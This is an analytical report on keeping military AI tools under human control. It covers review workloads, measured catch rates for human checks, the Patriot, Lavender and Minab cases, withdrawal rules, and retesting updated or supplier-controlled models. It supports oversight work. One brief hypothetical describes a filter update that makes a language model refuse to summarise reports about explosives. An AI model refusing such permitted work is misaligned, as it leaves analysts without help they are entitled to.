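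The commander also needs to know how far to trust the tool itself. For high-risk products, the Ministry of Defence recommends giving the person who owns the risk relevant information on how the AI was developed, used and assured. This information could also include the expert's verdicts.

### Workload and choosing what to review

The vehicle detector produces 2,000 flags a day. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Keeping 21 on duty every day would require about 30 people working five days a week. Few headquarters have 30 spare imagery analysts, and one that did might be able to find the vehicles without the detector.

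Recent operations have been on a similar scale. Military Times cites a report that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. At 20 targets a session, vetting them all would have taken 50 sessions. Staff can prepare much of a first day's list years in advance, but not the targets they find during the war. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) quotes an executive at Palantir, the company behind the Maven targeting system, who claimed that one person had done the planning work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Even working 12 hours every day, that person would have had about five minutes per target, including any checking. The claim comes from a supplier and may be exaggerated, but a proper check would be impossible at that pace.

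Most units will therefore have to choose what to review. Suppose the headquarters finds another 20 analyst hours a day, enough for 240 five-minute checks, and plans to strike 40 of the flagged objects. As before, 10% of all flags are wrong. For the table, we assume that 40% of the detector's least confident flags are wrong, and that errors are as common among the most consequential flags as among the rest.

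| How the unit picks 240 flags | Wrong flags among them | Caught at an 80% catch rate | Planned strikes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24 | 19 | About 5 of 40 |
| Lowest confidence first | 96 | 77 | Unknown |
| Greatest consequence first | 24 | 19 | All 40 |

Choosing which outputs to check by the detector's confidence finds four times as many errors, but it misses errors the detector makes with high confidence, such as those over snow. It also wouldn't catch errors caused by an outdated database, because a building still listed as a naval base would not lower the software's confidence.

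Choosing which outputs to check by their consequences covers every planned strike, but someone has to know in advance how people will use an output. A flag that nobody planned to act on can become a target within hours, so the unit has to check again whenever the use changes. Staff who want to avoid a delay may also describe a risky decision as routine. A fixed list of uses that always need a check, such as any strike, leaves less room for this.

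Checking a random sample leaves about 35 of the 40 planned strikes unchecked, so it cannot be the only protection for high-stakes decisions. But it can find errors that neither the detector nor the staff expected, and the monitoring team still depends on it.

The headquarters can combine all three. It could give each of the 40 planned strikes 15 minutes, which takes ten hours. Checking the random sample of 102 flags that the team needs for monitoring takes another eight and a half. That leaves an hour and a half, enough to check 18 of the least confident flags.

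If the commander then decides on 80 strikes a day, checking them will take all 20 hours. The headquarters will have to find more reviewers, delay some strikes or cut the time for each check. Cutting the time is easiest because nobody has to ask for anything. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may already be moving faster than people can authenticate targets. A headquarters can guard against rushed checks by setting a minimum time for each one and letting the number of reviewers limit the number of strikes.

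## How well expert checks catch errors

The 80% and 30% catch rates used above were assumptions. Few catch rates have been measured, even though almost every plan for AI in intelligence or targeting includes a human reviewer. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for analysing public information, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" component of responsible use. The evidence comes mainly from experiments, most of them outside the armed forces, and from a few operations in which people failed to stop a fatal error.

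### Automation bias in a military task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Britain, the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten more with only seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and some of its features hidden. In most of these rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, that was wrong about half the time.

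Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The probability of a change after AI advice was highest, at 25%, for participants with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Participants who had failed every practice round of the task changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

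These figures aren't catch rates, because changing an answer to correct a mistake after good advice is proper use of the AI. Participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with more thoroughly hidden features, so the effect of time is hard to isolate.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the comparison group in 18.2%, which suggests catch rates of about 92% and 82%.

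The real rates were probably much lower, because the researchers counted only people who switched to the wrong answer. If a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI, the error got through without being counted. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. If their first answers were as accurate in the main task, the cadets would have ended up right in roughly 71% of the cases where the AI was wrong (0.77 × 0.917), and the public in about 43%.

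Kahn and colleagues think training probably contributed to the difference between the cadets and the public, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decisions, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets were also volunteers from a single American academy, and none of them faced a real enemy. In the combined sample, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for whether someone was a cadet.

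The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been through extensive testing (8.5% of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). This is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that a reviewer is more likely to miss a rare error from a well-tested system.

For the same reason, laboratory catch rates may be too optimistic for systems in service. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on urgent medical decisions, gave each participant 12 recommendations, three of them wrong. This ratio was meant to produce enough errors to study without destroying trust in the system. By comparison, the vehicle detector at its acceptable limit is wrong in one flag out of ten, and a better one might be wrong in one out of 50. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently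 accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Analysts may therefore check flags less carefully when the detector is usually right.

The aircraft experiments also measured only one type of automation bias, following wrong advice. They could not measure how often people overlook something because the software raised no alert. That could be the more dangerous mistake for a headquarters that treats a lack of alerts as evidence that a road is clear.

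Although some experiments find that people trust machines too much, a study of strike decisions described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, found no such automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially if many civilians could die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers warned against relying on a single study. The result also doesn't show how often people catch errors, because extra detail can make them more willing to approve a wrong target as well as a right one.

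### How professionals do

*EduPanel* (2026) directly measured how often experts catch an AI's errors. Researchers planted errors in some of the AI's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They noticed 51% of the things the AI had wrongly reported, but 40% of the things it had missed. At the overall rates, a check on 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, would let 56 errors through and reject 90 correct outputs. The share of wrong outputs would fall only from 10% before the check to 6.5% of those approved.

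The same experts rarely revised their own ratings of the videos after seeing the AI's. They revised 17% of them when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. Keeping their ratings protected them from many of the AI's errors, but they also gained little from its correct ratings.

Experts can also fail completely to catch errors if they see only the output. The review of open-source intelligence tools describes an experiment in which ten experts judged fabricated cyber-threat reports genuine as often as authentic ones. The sample is tiny, but the result is plausible because a fluent report can describe an invented attack as convincingly as a real one. Reviewers would need to check the computer records behind a report to tell the difference.

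*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) looked more closely at how people miss errors. Its 36 participants supervised an AI agent that wrote programs, some of which failed visibly while others contained silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. An intelligence officer could make the same mistakes by checking that every claim in a summary has a citation without reading the cited passages, or by reading a passage and overlooking the word "possibly".

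There is some evidence that training helps with the narrow skill of telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested 32 intelligence analysts in a randomised experiment with 2,544 judgements of individual images, and the analysts were better at this after training. The skill would help an analyst whose source material might be fake, but it wouldn't help one recognise that the detector has labelled a grain trailer in a genuine photograph as a launcher, because that requires knowledge of trailers.

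### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an analyst would in an expert check.

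The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |
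| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |

These results put limits on the share of AI errors that people caught. Out of 1,000 bird photographs, the AI alone would misclassify 270 and people working with it only 100, so people must have corrected at least 170 of the AI's errors, or 63%. Out of 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone would misclassify 270 and people working with it 310, so people must have introduced 40 more errors than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

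This is another reason an expert check on the vehicle detector can become less useful as the software improves. However, the meta-analysis measured overall performance, and a check before a strike can be worthwhile even if it lowers overall accuracy.

The pattern is the same with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the much smaller set of results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong.

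The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This supports giving the analyst new evidence instead of asking for a second opinion on the same image. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant benefit. Participants recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than others did. None of these comparisons proves cause and effect, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

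### Patriot missiles in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles hit a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn, whose sources include the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the Tornado accident, describe a series of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy weapons both made errors. The units usually relied on the automated settings, which made it harder for people to stop the mistakes.

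That practice means the deference didn't come only from one operator's misplaced trust. An operator who follows the automated setting is doing what the organisation normally expects, and has very little time to find a good reason to depart from it. An operator who also sees the aircraft only as a symbol on the system's own screen is unlikely to find one. A list of friendly flights or a call to an air controller could provide a reason, if the information arrives before the decision to fire.

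Crews can also wrongly reject correct output from their software. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that answer. A rule that simply told crews to distrust their software would not have prevented the shootdown.

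### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to help identify suspected fighters in Gaza. According to press accounts, about 90% of the system's identifications were correct in a sample check, and officers then relied on it, checking each person only very briefly. A War on the Rocks article on British guardrails for military AI mentions reports from officers that they spent only 20 seconds on a target. It also notes that Amnesty International and an independent UN commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, in part through the reported use of Lavender. Israel denies the allegations.

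If the press accounts are right, the officers used an average to justify decisions about individuals. At 90% accuracy, 100 of every 1,000 people identified would not be fighters. In 20 seconds, a reviewer might notice an obvious error, such as a child's age on the file, but would not have time to find out whether a phone linked to a fighter had since passed to his brother.

However, Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds for each check were probably incorrect. They think the way the military used Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were prepared to accept. If they are right, changing the outcome would require a stricter rule about how much confidence a strike needs. If the rules allow a strike on someone who is 90% likely to be a fighter, a careful reviewer who spends an hour and reaches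 the same 90% will still approve it.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab is the best-documented recent case, but much of the detail comes from anonymous officials because the Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry. A Bloomberg investigation relied on more than two dozen current and former officials, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The table separates the stronger evidence from what remains uncertain.

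| Question | Supported by physical evidence or photographs | Reported by officials | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the data out of date? | Walls separated the school from the military site by about 2017, and a football pitch was visible in 2018 | An analyst's 2019 note never reached the main targeting database | Why later reviews didn't correct the database |
| What did the AI do? | None | Some staff relied too heavily on the Maven targeting system and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence | How much Maven influenced the choice of this target |
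| Did people check the target? | None | No member of the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike | What the final reviewers saw and how long they spent |
| Who fired the missiles? | Fragments came from a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have | Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible | Whether the strike was a war crime |

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in the Minab strike and another strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding. The United States has denied the claims, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The finding is about the legality of the attack, so it doesn't settle whether AI or human reviewers were more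 to blame for the choice of target.

Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that there is no evidence Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Palantir's defence may be correct and still point to a serious problem. If the officials' account is accurate, some staff thought the software would catch outdated intelligence, while Palantir thought that was somebody else's job. Each could rely on the other, and nobody checked. Ordinary automation-bias experiments don't measure this form of deference, because their participants know that they are responsible for checking the answer.

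Lack of time probably made matters worse. Officials said the order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to finalise targets, and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. But the earlier reviews, carried out without wartime pressure, hadn't corrected the database either, so more time with the same file might not have helped. According to Free Press Journal, the New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old.

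The missing civilian-harm review could have helped more. Those teams map where civilians live and gather, so they might have brought evidence that wasn't in the target file. They might still have missed the error, but they would have been looking for a school rather than confirming the record of a military base. The Pentagon had cut their staff before the war.

### Can human review still work in fast operations?

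Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, wrote during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the rest of his statement, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), he said that AI can reduce work that once took hours or even days to seconds. Critics doubt that both claims can hold at once. If preparation takes seconds and the human check takes 15 minutes, the check becomes the slowest part of the operation, and commanders will want to shorten it.

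LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a blog post from a British AI security research partnership, argues that human review works well for slower, low-risk tasks but isn't enough for faster and more autonomous systems. People can't always keep up with manipulated or degraded data, and they can't catch faults they can't see. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that AI moves parts of human judgement into the system, so a person may still press the button, but only after the software has made many of the judgements about what matters.

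War on the Rocks (2026) calls a related problem the "triage trap". In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has removed the alternatives before the commander looks. An analyst who sees only the vehicle detector's top 50 flags may judge every one correctly and never learn about a launcher ranked 51st. The article blames institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty, since software only puts their priorities into effect faster.

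Boardman and McNeish, the British defence scientists who warned of nominal control, accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible. An enemy may cut communications, a defensive weapon may have to react too fast for a person to intervene, or one person may have too many systems to watch. They propose exercising more control in advance. Commanders can limit where, when and how long a system operates, and decide which events will make it stop. A Patriot battery, for instance, could be barred from firing automatically into an air corridor that friendly aircraft use. Engineers, trainers and those who write the rules of engagement also share this control.

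The reply is convincing for dangers that people can foresee, because a planner can draw an air corridor on a map before the battle. But a geographic limit doesn't protect a school that the map wrongly shows as a naval base. To catch that kind of error, someone still has to compare the target with fresh evidence, and the operation has to allow time for it.

Slowing down therefore helps with some failures much more than others.

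| Failure | Would more time help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer trusts the AI's label too much | Only partly | Recording a first judgement before seeing the label |
| The reviewer has only seconds | Yes | Fewer targets or more reviewers |
| The reviewer has no independent evidence | Only if there is another source to consult | Fresh photographs, local knowledge or another sensor |
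| The reviewer and the AI use the same faulty database | Not by itself | A source that doesn't draw on that database |
| The AI never shows the right option | Not by itself | Checking a sample of what the AI left out |

Software can do some of this work. After the Minab strike, Palantir added tools that search for outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a target, and an anonymous source quoted in the press says they have already found some anomalies. This is promising, especially because software can re-examine thousands of files overnight. But there is no public figure for how many wrong targets the tools miss. If staff assume the tools catch everything, they will repeat the mistake that officials described in Minab.

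The cadets rejected most of the wrong advice, and people who were good at recognising birds corrected well over half of the AI's mistakes. These results contradict the strongest claim against human review, that people merely approve whatever the machine suggests. But participants in the aircraft task could see the evidence they needed, and the time limit applied only to their first answer. In Minab, according to the officials, the decisive evidence was in a system that the reviewers didn't use. The critics are therefore right about operations where reviewers have neither time nor separate evidence. In those conditions, a commander should assume that the error rate of approved targets is little lower than the AI's own.

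A headquarters can test which of these descriptions fits its own reviewers by planting errors for them to find, as long as it removes the errors before anyone can act on them. Suppose analysts catch 40 of 50 planted errors on a quiet day. Their true catch rate for errors of that kind is then probably between 67% and 89%. If the same analysts catch only 15 of 50 on the busiest day of an operation, the commander has good reason to cut the number of targets.

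## Responding when a limit is crossed or the system changes

On Tuesday morning, the vehicle detector's team finishes scoring Monday's sample of 102 flags and finds that 19 were wrong, which is above the alarm level of 16. The headquarters has to decide whether to trust the alarm and whether to keep using the detector in the meantime.

### From the alarm to a decision

Many alarms will be false. Suppose the detector usually runs at its 10% limit and its error rate jumps to 20% on one day in 100. Over 1,000 days, the daily test will catch about nine of the ten jumps on the first day, but it will also raise about 47 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six will be real.

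The team therefore checks another 102 of Monday's flags. The evidence on them has already arrived, so the check takes eight and a half hours of analysts' time but no waiting. If the second sample also reaches the alarm level, the chance of a real failure rises to almost 80%. In this case, 21 of the second 102 flags are wrong. The team should also look for faults in the scoring, such as a new analyst who counts burnt-out tanks differently.

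Users need a warning before this second check is finished, because the team can tolerate only 400 excess errors and the detector may already have made that many. If the alarm is false, asking people to confirm every flag before acting on it wastes a few hours of work, and the headquarters can lift the restriction the same evening.

Next, the team looks for a pattern in the 204 results. Errors are spread evenly across terrain and time of day, but not across the drones, some of which received new camera software on Saturday night.

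| Source of the flags | Checked | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones with the old camera software | 136 | 12 | 9% |
| Drones with the new camera software | 68 | 28 | 41% |

Comparing many groupings can turn up a pattern by chance, so the team should check some new flags from the suspect drones before it blames the camera software. It should also watch the other drones closely, because 12 wrong flags out of 136 could mean a true error rate of about 5% to 15%.

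The headquarters can now stop using the detector on the affected drones and have analysts search their footage by eye, starting with the most important roads. The warning to users should specify the drones, the start time and the forbidden uses. A convoy commander would learn very little from a warning of "reduced detector performance". Any other headquarters that received the flags needs the same warning.

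The review of earlier decisions has to go back to Saturday night, when the problem began. By Tuesday's alarm, the affected drones have produced about 1,600 flags. Suppose the log shows that officers used 45 of them in decisions. If those were typical, about 18 were wrong. Analysts should begin with decisions that someone can still change, such as planned strikes, and then correct reports already sent elsewhere. Completed strikes may need an investigation. Analysts should also recheck roads that officers marked as clear, because the new software may have missed real vehicles as well as reported false ones.

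Restoring the old camera software may take an hour, while retraining the detector on the new images could take days. Either way, returning the detector to service takes more evidence than suspending it did. The team must show with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of flags are wrong. If the repaired detector's true rate of wrong flags is 6%, the team needs to check about 398 flags to have a good chance of passing, and no more than 29 of them may be wrong.

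The person who accepted the original risk should then decide whether to approve the detector again. The Ministry of Defence requires the risk owner to have appropriate access to information on the assumptions, known errors and weaknesses of any model, including a retrained one, before anyone reuses it.

### What the rules say about withdrawal

When someone finds an operational system behaving "outside the acceptable bounds", paragraph 91 of JSP 936 requires the organisation to take it out of use until a review "at the appropriate level".

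The Ministry of Defence gives this rule as an example in a paragraph about unacceptable ethical risks, such as severe harm that is already happening. The rule covers bounds of any kind, "including on ethical grounds", so it is safer to assume that it applies to the 10% limit, although a headquarters might argue that a detector which merely wastes analysts' time doesn't qualify. An unconfirmed alarm is arguably not yet a finding. It is less clear whether a team may withdraw only part of a system, as in the camera example, though that seems reasonable if the team can reliably separate the affected drones.

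The rule requires a review before the system returns to use, so a reviewer could send the detector back with a narrower operational design domain (ODD) before engineers have repaired it. The ministry doesn't define the "appropriate level". The natural choice is whoever approved the system's risk, but for a severe risk that is the second permanent under-secretary, who can't review every alarm from a combat headquarters.

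American rules put more weight on the ability to switch a system off. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating functions. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or ask the operator for more input. These provisions don't require commanders to withdraw a weapon whose error rate has crossed a limit. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover the vehicle detector on a surveillance drone.

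The directive provides for monitoring to identify when a change in the weapon or its environment requires more testing. New enemy decoys could lead to a retest even if the weapon stayed the same. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the American Responsible AI Toolkit, covers a wider range of systems and adds the option of returning a system to an earlier version. It also recommends setting conditions in advance for automatically retiring a system.

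### When withdrawal itself costs lives

Even when its performance falls to the unacceptable level, the vehicle detector finds about 1,600 of the area's 2,250 military vehicles. Without it, analysts would have time to review only a quarter of the footage and would find about 470. If a convoy is already on the road, switching off the detector could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

In an emergency, it is more useful to compare the faulty system with its fallback than with a perfect system, which isn't available. Suppose an automated gun at a base normally stops nine out of ten attacking drones, a fault reduces this to six, and crews aiming by hand can stop only three. Withdrawing the gun would let seven out of ten drones through instead of four. If the fault instead makes the gun fire at friendly helicopters, the base could ground the helicopters or block automatic fire into their corridor.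 Switching to the fallback may also leave the base with neither method working for several minutes.

JSP 936 does not clearly allow a commander to keep using a system that has crossed its limit, even in such cases. Paragraph 91 requires organisations to halt deployment "in a safe manner", which may allow time to finish a dangerous task. Paragraph 93 accepts that AI ethical risks may require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, and requires the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to ensure that the risks are identified and managed.

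The best solution is to agree on restricted modes when approving the system, so that a headquarters doesn't have to invent an exception under fire. The detector's plan might look like this:

| Situation | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | People confirm every flag before use | Shift supervisor |
| Confirmed failure | Withdraw the detector from the affected drones | Head of the monitoring team |
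| Withdrawal would put lives at immediate risk | Use flags only to warn friendly forces, for up to 12 hours | Commander, in writing |
| Return to normal use | Lift the restrictions after a retest | Person who accepted the original risk |

Under this plan, stopping the detector takes less authority than restarting it. The people closest to the system will usually notice a problem first, while a commander who needs results has a reason to explain it away. The harm may also fall on civilians, who have no part in the decision, so the emergency mode allows warnings but not strikes.

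A junior operator could still switch off a useful system by mistake during a battle. For air defence, where a mistaken stop could be fatal within seconds, operators should use only modes they have rehearsed. The opposite risk is that a commander could renew the 12-hour period every day until the limit became meaningless.

### Why an update needs fresh evidence

If the team has checked 3,000 flags over a month and found 6% of them wrong, that error rate may not hold when the supplier delivers a retrained version, because nobody has checked the new version's flags. The new version will flag objects that the old one ignored, and it may make more errors in woodland even if its average error rate is unchanged.

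A regression test runs the new version on cases with known answers to check for errors the old version didn't make. The total score can rise even when some of these new errors are serious. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and the new one gets 920. The new version may have corrected 70 old errors and made 50 new ones. If 15 of the new errors are on images of air-defence launchers, the headquarters may be better off with the old version. The team should add the images involved in each serious incident to the test, and keep some of the test secret so that the supplier can't train on it.

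The Ministry of Defence requires teams to involve users in testing updates and retrained systems. An analyst may have learned to distrust the old version's low-confidence flags, and that habit could do harm if the new version assigns confidence differently.

Running both versions on the same live footage gives more realistic evidence. Users see only the old version's flags while the new one runs in the background, and analysts need to check only the flags on which the versions differ. In one day, the two versions might agree on 1,850 flags:

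| Flags | Total | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the old version only | 150 | 110 | 40 |
| From the new version only | 170 | 80 | 90 |

Checking these 320 flags takes about 27 hours. The new version produces 50 more wrong flags and finds 30 fewer vehicles, so the team should reject it. The comparison doesn't show vehicles that both versions missed or other errors they share.

Testing a new version on recorded footage works less well for a driverless vehicle. If the new version would have turned left where the old one turned right, the footage after the turn doesn't show what the new version would have faced. Engineers need a simulator or a test track from that point on.

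If the new version passes, one unit can use it before the others. Suppose ten units each produce 2,000 flags a day and the update raises the error rate from 10% to 20%. Releasing it to all ten at once would cause 2,000 extra errors a day. Releasing it to one unit for two days first would limit the extra errors to 400 in total, though the other nine would have to wait slightly longer for a good update.

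Paragraph 181 of JSP 936 requires procedures to assure acceptable behaviour when teams intend to modify an AI, but sets no checking rate. The team could double its 102 daily checks for the first week after a change. It could also start its cumulative-sum chart at 25 points instead of zero, with the alarm still at 50. A jump to a 20% error rate would then take about 70 checks to detect instead of 110. Starting at 25 adds roughly a 4% chance of an early false alarm if the new version's error rate is at the 10% limit.

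Under paragraph 176, substantive changes to the equipment that hosts the AI need fresh evidence too. A day's test on one drone would probably have revealed the problem with the camera update, which may have looked like routine maintenance.

### Models that a supplier controls

When a language model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier can change the model, its instructions or its safety filters without the customer noticing, and the model's name on the screen may stay the same.

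A team can watch for changes in the model by giving it a fixed set of test tasks every day. Answers vary from run to run, so one different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. But if 12 of 200 test summaries contained a serious error last week and 30 do today, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about three times in 1,000. The team can then ask the supplier what changed. It still needs to monitor real tasks, because a supplier could improve the model's answers on the test tasks without improving its other work.

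The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum doesn't define a material change. Even a small update to a safety filter could matter if it made the model refuse to summarise reports about explosives. An approval process could also delay an urgent repair, so the contract should name someone who can approve one at night.

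The customer needs access to outputs, version numbers and logs to gather evidence about the model's errors. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes American rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. Approved AI services must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use, and software teams must record the models and versions they used. The rules cover only software development, but the same terms would suit an intelligence tool.

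*AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, uses an invented British case to show how contracts for defence AI can fail. A supplier forbids the use of its tool to guide lethal force and keeps the right to suspend the service. A contractor then connects the tool to another system, and the tool's output contributes to a decision about a drone's task. The customer points out that a human made the decision, but the supplier considers the use too close to targeting. By then, suspending the tool may cause disruption because the customer relies on it. The article recommends agreeing on change control, audit logs and escalation routes early, and testing them in practice. Public procurement rules often limit later changes to a contract, so logs left out of the original terms may be hard to get afterwards.

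The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic shows that a customer can also end the service. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Anthropic had refused unrestricted use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and it is challenging the decision in court. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Claude was among the few models available on classified systems, largely through the Maven targeting platform, and that the military had used it during the conflict with Iran.

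Replacing Anthropic's models took months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael's estimate on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael called sole reliance on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. He also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, but this doesn't show whether the replacements make fewer mistakes.

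Having several suppliers makes the loss of one less damaging, but it also adds monitoring work. If a headquarters uses three models for the same task and needs 102 checks a day to detect a failure in each, it needs 306 a day in total. A spare model can't serve as a fallback until someone has tested it on the headquarters' own reports.

### The American push to field new models quickly

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a memorandum on 9 January ordering its AI office to make it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The department must treat this speed as a primary criterion when it buys models. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding, and a board that meets monthly can waive requirements that aren't set by law. The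 memorandum asserts that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

A sensible argument for updating models quickly is that a month's delay leaves users with errors that a newer model might avoid. The memorandum also calls for continuous field experiments and quick feedback, and requires measures of usage and "mission impact". But it sets no rule for retesting a new model or monitoring its error rate. A model that people like but seldom check could score well on usage.

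The June White House memorandum also calls for rapid access to new models, along with "rigorous" testing and evaluation. It gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review, including methods for keeping high-security systems working once in use. It also rescinded the previous administration's 2024 memorandum and related guidance, which probably includes the framework that required regular monitoring of high-impact AI. Officials had 90 days to issue a replacement policy and update Directive 3000.09. No updated directive has been found.

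Monthly updates make targeted tests before release more important, because each version is replaced before its rare failures are likely to show up. At 102 checks a day, a version that lasts 30 days gets 3,060 checks, about a tenth of what the team would need to confirm that it stays within the limit for wrongly flagged ambulances.

The Pentagon has sometimes moved more slowly than it planned. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil in July. GenAI.mil is the department's AI platform and has 1.7 million users. ChatGPT arrived with Grok on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Adding a supplier is harder than updating an existing model, so we can infer little from this delay about the 30-day aim. On a platform this large, though, a faulty update could cause many errors. If users produced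 170,000 summaries a day and an update raised the share with serious errors from 2% to 3%, there would be 1,700 more bad summaries a day.

### Learning from rejections and incidents

When an imagery analyst rejects a flag, the monitoring team should hear about it the same day. The team can't add the rejection to its random sample, because the analyst checked that flag for its importance rather than at random. But if analysts who normally reject 12% of the flags behind planned strikes suddenly reject 25%, the team has good reason to take an extra random sample.

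Analysts' written reasons for rejecting detections can be more useful than the number of rejections. If they give "grain trailer" as the reason nine times in a month, that suggests adding a regression test and perhaps a separate limit for farmland at harvest time. A drop in rejections is harder to interpret, because the detector may have improved or the analysts may be tired and missing errors. Planting known errors among the outputs they review can help to show which.

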